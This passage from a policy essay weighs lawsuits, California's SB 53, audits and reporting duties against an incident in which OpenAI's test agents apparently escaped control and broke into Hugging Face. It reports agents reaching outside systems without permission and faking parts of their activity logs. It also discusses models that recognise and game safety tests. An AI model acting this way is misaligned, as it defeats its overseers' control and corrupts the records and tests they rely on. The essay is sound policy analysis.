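California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the larger case on 16 November, also in San Francisco. He is suing the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on behalf of the people of the state. He is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which lets public officials act against conditions that endanger the community. He wants civil penalties, an order that OpenAI change its practices, and the surrender of any profits from risky practices. Besides the misleading statements and lost control described earlier, he alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

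OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including publishing detailed technical reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80-odd occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control, the maximum would be about $200,000. If it instead counted each of a million Californians who had read misleading safety claims, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

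The orders that Bonta and LASST are seeking matter more for safety than any penalty, because they would govern OpenAI's future tests. If Bonta wins, a judge could in effect write safety rules for one frontier developer without any AI safety statute. That would be a more forceful use of the general law than awarding damages after an accident. But the rules would come late, since Bonta filed four months after the intrusion and a contested case may take years. A court can order changes sooner if a claimant persuades it that the danger is urgent. Lotz notes that Florida's attorney general asked for such an order on 28 September, to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

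### Federal and state inquiries

Nguyen and colleagues list the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee among those investigating, along with a coalition of states and, separately, the attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. The coalition has accused OpenAI of failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

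Most of these pressures rest on powers that existed before frontier AI, and none is a form of voluntary discipline. A state attorney general can investigate a business for deception whether or not it sells AI models. A Senate subcommittee can question witnesses and embarrass a company but can't fine it.

Investigators can also demand documents that a company wants to keep private. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August. California served one on 29 September as part of a formal investigation announced in August, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Bonta later complained that OpenAI had answered mostly with public material, which suggests that even a subpoena does not quickly get outsiders the full record.

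### How much of the response was voluntary

OpenAI behaved better than one might expect of a company facing lawsuits. It took public responsibility a day after confirming that the models were its own, and a day before that announcement it had described a separate, smaller escape. It slowed its research, accepted a 20% increase in computing for parts of its training, delayed a product and let in outside assessors, all without an order from an AI-specific regulator. Its openness seems to have influenced competitors. Anthropic checked its own tests after the intrusion and disclosed three unrelated cases of models breaking into real systems, and Meta has made a similar admission.

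But Hugging Face had already gone public on 16 July, and OpenAI's infrastructure held the evidence of who was responsible, so keeping quiet would have meant hiding the answer from a victim that was looking for it. The disclosures that followed were incomplete. According to Nguyen and colleagues, outside researchers or the companies concerned have since revealed at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI. Constantin mentions an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that programmers use to share code, and others on Australian government websites.

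OpenAI also influenced what the outside reviewers could examine. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at the company. Their report, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine a shorter period, from 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning in May or the slow shutdown in late July. The reviewers also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would be enough. However, they wrote that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing more that was important to their conclusions.

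It is difficult to tell from the dates whether OpenAI acted out of conscience or legal caution. It began shutting down its research models on 23 July, a month before Alabama's subpoena and two months before the first suit over the intrusion, which supports conscience as the motive. By the second pause, however, at least two states were investigating, and the burst of announcements in late September coincided with Florida's request for an injunction, California's subpoena and a meeting of AI executives with President Trump. OpenAI also knew that a person who broke into Hugging Face's servers would have committed a crime, and that the government had taken Anthropic's newest models off the market with a single letter in June.

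The baseline includes criminal law, consumer law and the government's ad hoc powers, so legal pressure does not by itself count against it. If OpenAI acted mainly because it feared prosecutors, the general law was partly working as intended. The more serious objection is that all the same pressures existed on 27 June, when staff let the test continue, and on 7 July, when the company restarted it. Neither the prospect of a lawsuit nor the coming share sale changed those decisions. Stopping would have immediately delayed some of OpenAI's research, while an attack on another company must have seemed unlikely.

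Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that calling the agents "rogue" helps OpenAI avoid blame for ordinary management failures. They see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. They are right about the decision to resume on 7 July, because people made it. But the September escape happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls, and its own models kept finding new weaknesses in October, so better management alone might not have been enough.

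OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the intrusion as a reason for stronger standards across the industry and urges governments to "enact safety and security requirements". OpenAI therefore does not treat its own response as a substitute for regulation. It might want its rivals to bear the same costs, but that is a sensible reason to want a common rule.

### Why a worse accident could go differently

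Hugging Face was better equipped to respond than most victims would be. It noticed the intrusion, had the expertise to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, and could talk directly to OpenAI's executives. If the agents had disabled a small hospital's computers, the hospital might never have learned which company was responsible. If patients had died, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have advised it to publish much less, because any admission could have helped the families prove negligence.

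OpenAI could also trace what happened from its logs, because the agents ran on its own machines. A developer would have no such logs if a thief copied its model and ran it elsewhere. Because the damage was small, the case did not test whether OpenAI could pay for a catastrophe, or how it would behave if liability threatened to bankrupt it.

SB 53's duties on safety frameworks and incident reports already applied to OpenAI, so none of this took place under a pure no-regulation baseline. The law's definition of a reportable incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It may not have covered this intrusion, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had to consider whether it did. Without SB 53's duties, the company might still have apologised to Hugging Face and tightened its controls, but it would have had less reason to keep its promise to pause at the "Critical"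 threshold.

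## Whether rules built on measurable proxies would add assurance

SB 53 selects the developers it covers by their training operations and annual revenue, neither of which is dangerous in itself. Supporters of such rules accept that the measures are imperfect. Their argument has three premises:

1. Under the baseline, developers bear too little of the cost of the largest risks they impose on bystanders.
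2. An imperfect measure still carries some information about those risks.
3. A public authority can enforce a duty attached to the measure.

The conclusion that a rule built on a proxy gives more assurance than no rule holds only if the rule adds more assurance than it removes by weakening lawsuits, insurance or public vigilance.

### Contracts and resilience as alternatives

The first premise has support from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI and who dislikes AI liability. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (February 2025), he argues that American software grew quickly partly because people could rarely sue its developers, and he fears that tort claims over AI could end that growth.

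Ball would rather let developers and customers divide the risk by contract. A developer might offer a florist generous cover for its AI agent's mistakes and a hospital much less, with AI systems negotiating the terms for both sides. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would publish basic information about how they trained and tested each model. In return, developers would gain protection from tort claims.

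In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that bystanders have no contract with the developer. Ball replied that contracts can cover some harm to third parties, and that he suspected the remaining cases were relatively rare. In the attack on a town's water, though, the only contract was between the developer and the attacker, and neither had any reason to promise the residents compensation.

Ball does not think contracts alone can deal with catastrophes, and he concedes that liability "only weakly incentivizes companies to mitigate" such risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme losses. He suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards limited to catastrophic risk. So he largely accepts the first premise for the harms that matter most here.

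In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different defence of doing less to models. They argue that a developer often can't make a model safe against misuse because the model lacks context. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, so an email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They want governments to build resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, instead of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. They warn that such concentration would create single points of failure.

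Resilience has an advantage over rules for developers because it works whichever model the attacker uses. A water plant that keeps its control system off the internet is safer from attacks using stolen, foreign or freely downloadable models. But the town pays for that protection while the developer earns the revenue, and some defences, such as a vaccine against a new virus, take months to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour requirements to report harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers, so they are arguing more against licensing models than for having no AI-specific rules.

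### What a passed test reveals

Suppose developers are about to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test flags 4 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Before the test, an outsider would put the chance that a given model is dangerous at 10%. After the test, the chance is 4 in 13, or about 31%, for a flagged model and 6 in 87, or about 7%, for one that wasn't flagged.

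The second premise is true of this test, but a failure is much more informative than a pass. Requiring developers to add safeguards after a failure would do some good, but a regulator that certified every passing model as safe would be badly wrong about six of them.

The test may also become less informative once a developer stands to gain or lose money on the result. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model could likewise behave well because it recognises a test, without anyone at the company intending it. When xAI's later model scored 49% on a dishonesty test with a 50% limit, the score alone couldn't show whether the model had become more honest or just better at the test. Keeping the questions secret, as Gray Swan does, helps against deliberate coaching but not against a model that recognises it is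 being tested.

Training compute is a much cruder proxy for danger than a test score, but it is reasonably good at identifying companies worth examining. If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to write an unnecessary report. Models below the threshold are not necessarily safe.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 is the best available evidence on the third premise. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a report before releasing a new model. Developers must also report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public (Stanford Law School, *California's Disclosure Gambit*, 2026).

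The law does not tell a company which standards or methods to put in its framework, but it does require the company to follow that framework, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. This makes the company's commitments legally binding but does not ensure that they are good ones. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a company that discovered a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under the law to reduce it. That is right unless the company's framework commits it to act.

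The penalties are small. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, so a single fine is unlikely to deter it. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, and a public finding of guilt would also hurt the company's reputation and help anyone suing it.

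The first public allegation under California's SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As far as public reports show, California has not penalised any company under SB 53. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face intrusion, he relied on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

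The intrusion exposed a second weakness. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and one of its officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting (Mission Local). Most reportable categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside testing, according to Regulatory Oversight's summary (2025).

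The statute's actual exemption is a little narrower, covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, but the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption did not apply. The deception would still have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is a serious criticism of a transparency law, which is meant to let outsiders know what developers are doing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California two weeks later to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed.

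Supporters see SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for better laws later. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the state for choosing disclosure over rigid technical requirements. It notes that the state will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027, so some of the evidence has yet to appear. But although the law was meant to gather evidence, it did not require OpenAI to report the best-known loss of control in the law's first year.

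The third premise is therefore only partly true of SB 53. The state can easily tell whether a company has published a framework, but it has much more trouble telling whether the company follows it. It also can't enforce a safety standard, because the law doesn't contain one.

### Anthropic's two safety documents

On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. The company could have used its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law, but kept that policy separate and voluntary.

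Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, Anthropic put its detailed commitments where the law could not enforce them and gave the state a vague document that would be easy to comply with. If even the company with the best reputation for safety treats the law this way, she expects others to do the same.

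Anthropic gives a different reason. It says the compliance framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the voluntary policy describes what it believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. This makes some sense, because a company that risks a fine for every ambitious commitment it misses will make fewer of them. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no category.

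Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped its voluntary commitment to pause. It did so openly, and SB 53 would probably have allowed the change even if the commitment had been in Anthropic's compliance framework, because a company may revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version. The separation between the voluntary policy and the compliance framework matters more while a promise is still in force. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, the state can't fine it for breaching its framework, though the state might still be able to act if Anthropic misled the public, since SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

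Whatever Anthropic's motives, the law gives a company an incentive to promise little in the document that binds it. Legislators could weaken that incentive by setting minimum commitments. For example, they could require every company to state in its framework a level of risk it will not exceed, the evidence it will collect and what it will do if the evidence is unclear.

### When a rule weakens other pressures

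Passing a test could make customers, insurers and a company's own staff less watchful. Before 2008, financial regulators let banks hold less capital against securities with high credit ratings, which encouraged investors to rely on the ratings instead of their own analysis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

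The danger depends on how well the existing pressures were working. The table shows how many of the 10 dangerous models in the earlier example would reach the public if the test catches 4 of them. This assumes that the existing pressures catch the same share of the 6 models that pass the test as they would of all 10.

| Existing pressures would catch | No rule | Rule, other pressures unchanged | Rule, other pressures vanish |
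| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 of 10 | 9 | 5.4 | 6 |

In general, let t be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, b the share that existing pressures would catch without a rule, and k the fraction of those pressures that survives the rule. The rule leaves fewer dangerous models on the market when

(1 − t) × (1 − kb) < 1 − b.

If the other pressures vanish, k is zero and the condition becomes t > b, so the rule helps only if the test catches more than those pressures did.

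The objection that proxy rules create false confidence seems good for faults that users notice, such as a chatbot's flattery, because customers already get those corrected quickly. It is weaker for rules about biological weapons or loss of control, because customers and insurers do little about those risks now and so have less vigilance to lose.

Lawsuits need separate treatment because a legislature can abolish them. Following industry custom now helps a company in court but does not guarantee that it wins. Under one of Ball's proposed compromises, complying with industry best practices would effectively protect a company from liability. A company that ignored the practices could keep selling but would risk being held liable.

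A reader replied that this would let companies with a financial interest in weak standards decide what counts as reasonable care. Ball trusts experts more than juries. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he asks why juries and judges so often find safety problems in products that specialist regulators have approved, which he regards as a defect of the tort system. These findings could equally be a useful second check, particularly where the regulator relied on a test that misses most dangerous products.

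Federal rules can also displace state tort claims, depending partly on how Congress words the statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred most claims by a patient injured when it burst, because the medical device statute has a clause overriding state requirements that differ from federal ones. A year later the Court allowed a musician who had lost an arm to sue a drug company over a warning label that federal regulators had approved. The drug statute had no such clause for prescription drugs. Even a clause that preserves tort claims may not save all of them. The car safety statute says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. In 2000 the Court still barred a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the claim conflicted with the aims of a federal safety standard.

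A federal law could also remove state rules without replacing them. Gallagher reports that the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations called for overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

Losing tort claims would do more damage when the harm is small enough for the developer to pay for. The threat of liability was already too weak to make the $730 billion developer buy its safeguards, so removing that threat would not change its decision, though victims would lose whatever they could have collected. The resident with kidney damage would lose much more, because the developer could easily have paid her and had a financial reason to avoid injuring people like her.

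A rule can also strengthen lawsuits. Ball said on the Lawfare podcast that publishing safety plans would help clarify what reasonable care requires.

### Outdated thresholds and fixed costs

Fixed thresholds can go out of date quickly. If developers learn to use computing power three times as efficiently each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with roughly a ninth of the computing power that triggers the state laws.

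Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the California Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but legislators would still have to act on them. A law could instead lower the compute threshold automatically each year, but that would gradually capture ordinary models and small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan have proposed regulating large developers as companies, for example based on their research spending, instead of applying rules to individual models. Spending is also a flawed proxy, but a company can't get below a spending threshold just by training more efficiently.

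Ball has also argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed methods is a strength. In his view, the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead. Gallagher, who summarises his argument, agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that the companies subject to them shouldn't either. She points to accounting, where a non-profit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

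The other common complaint is that rules favour large companies. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but only 0.025% for one with sales of $20 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI has asked for more regulation, which naturally raises the suspicion that it wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford.

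At this level of cost, the complaint is not very persuasive for frontier AI. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million. A developer that can pay for that can probably pay $5 million more. A licensing system that delayed every model by six months would hurt start-ups more than established companies, because a start-up could run out of money while it waited and an established company could live on revenue from its existing products.

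### Independent audits

Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps its commitments, a problem that audits address. Akerman, a law firm, points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois will be the first state to require independent verification, with yearly audits beginning in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

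The auditor will check each company against its own standards (NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*, 2026). Such an audit would help in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company and its critics disagreed about whether it had followed its framework. But it would do little about a weak framework. Gallagher predicts that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance document because the document requires so little.

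How the company chooses and pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory picked and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

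The effect might be smaller for AI, because an AI auditor judges harder questions than how much dust a chimney emits. But the incentive is the same, and Illinois could copy the design fairly cheaply by assigning auditors itself and collecting the auditors' fees from the developers.

### Licensed private regulators

Two other weaknesses of the baseline are that companies write their own standards and governments lack the expertise to write better ones. To address both, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government could withdraw the licence of any firm that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

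Letting developers choose among competing regulators could keep technical rules more up to date than a statute can. But developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, much as issuers of mortgage securities could look for the agency that gave the best rating. The government would have to detect this from outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal it. Suppose the government requires each developer to keep its yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and a lax regulator lets five developers each run a yearly risk of 1 in 100. There is still about a 61% chance that none of the five has a catastrophe in ten years (0.99<sup>50</sup>), so the regulator would probably have a perfect record despite allowing a hundred times the permitted risk.

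The government would therefore need proxies to judge the regulators as well, such as how many planted faults they find. It could also license a single regulator, as in one of Ball's compromises, which is modelled on the private organisation that regulates American securities brokers. Developers then couldn't shop around for a regulator, but the competition that Hadfield and Clark hope for would also disappear. Ball would give developers protection from liability in exchange, so a jury could no longer be a second check if the regulator missed something.

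### Wider duties to report incidents

Liability strengthens the incentive not to look for dangers or disclose them, and reporting duties address that incentive. They would also give insurers some of the data they lack. Even *Trust but Verify*, which supports SB 53's approach, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A better definition would cover near misses as well as injuries. For example, it might require developers to report whenever a model reaches the internet or another system without permission, even during a test. OpenAI staff saw agents doing this on 26 May. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. The report alone would not have stopped the tests, but an official could have asked what OpenAI had changed before testing continued.

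Claimants could use such reports in court, so companies would have a reason to interpret "without permission" narrowly. Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. An AI agency could likewise waive fines for incidents that developers report promptly and impose much larger ones for incidents they hide. Legislators would not have to shield the underlying logs from lawsuits, so victims could still obtain the evidence they need.
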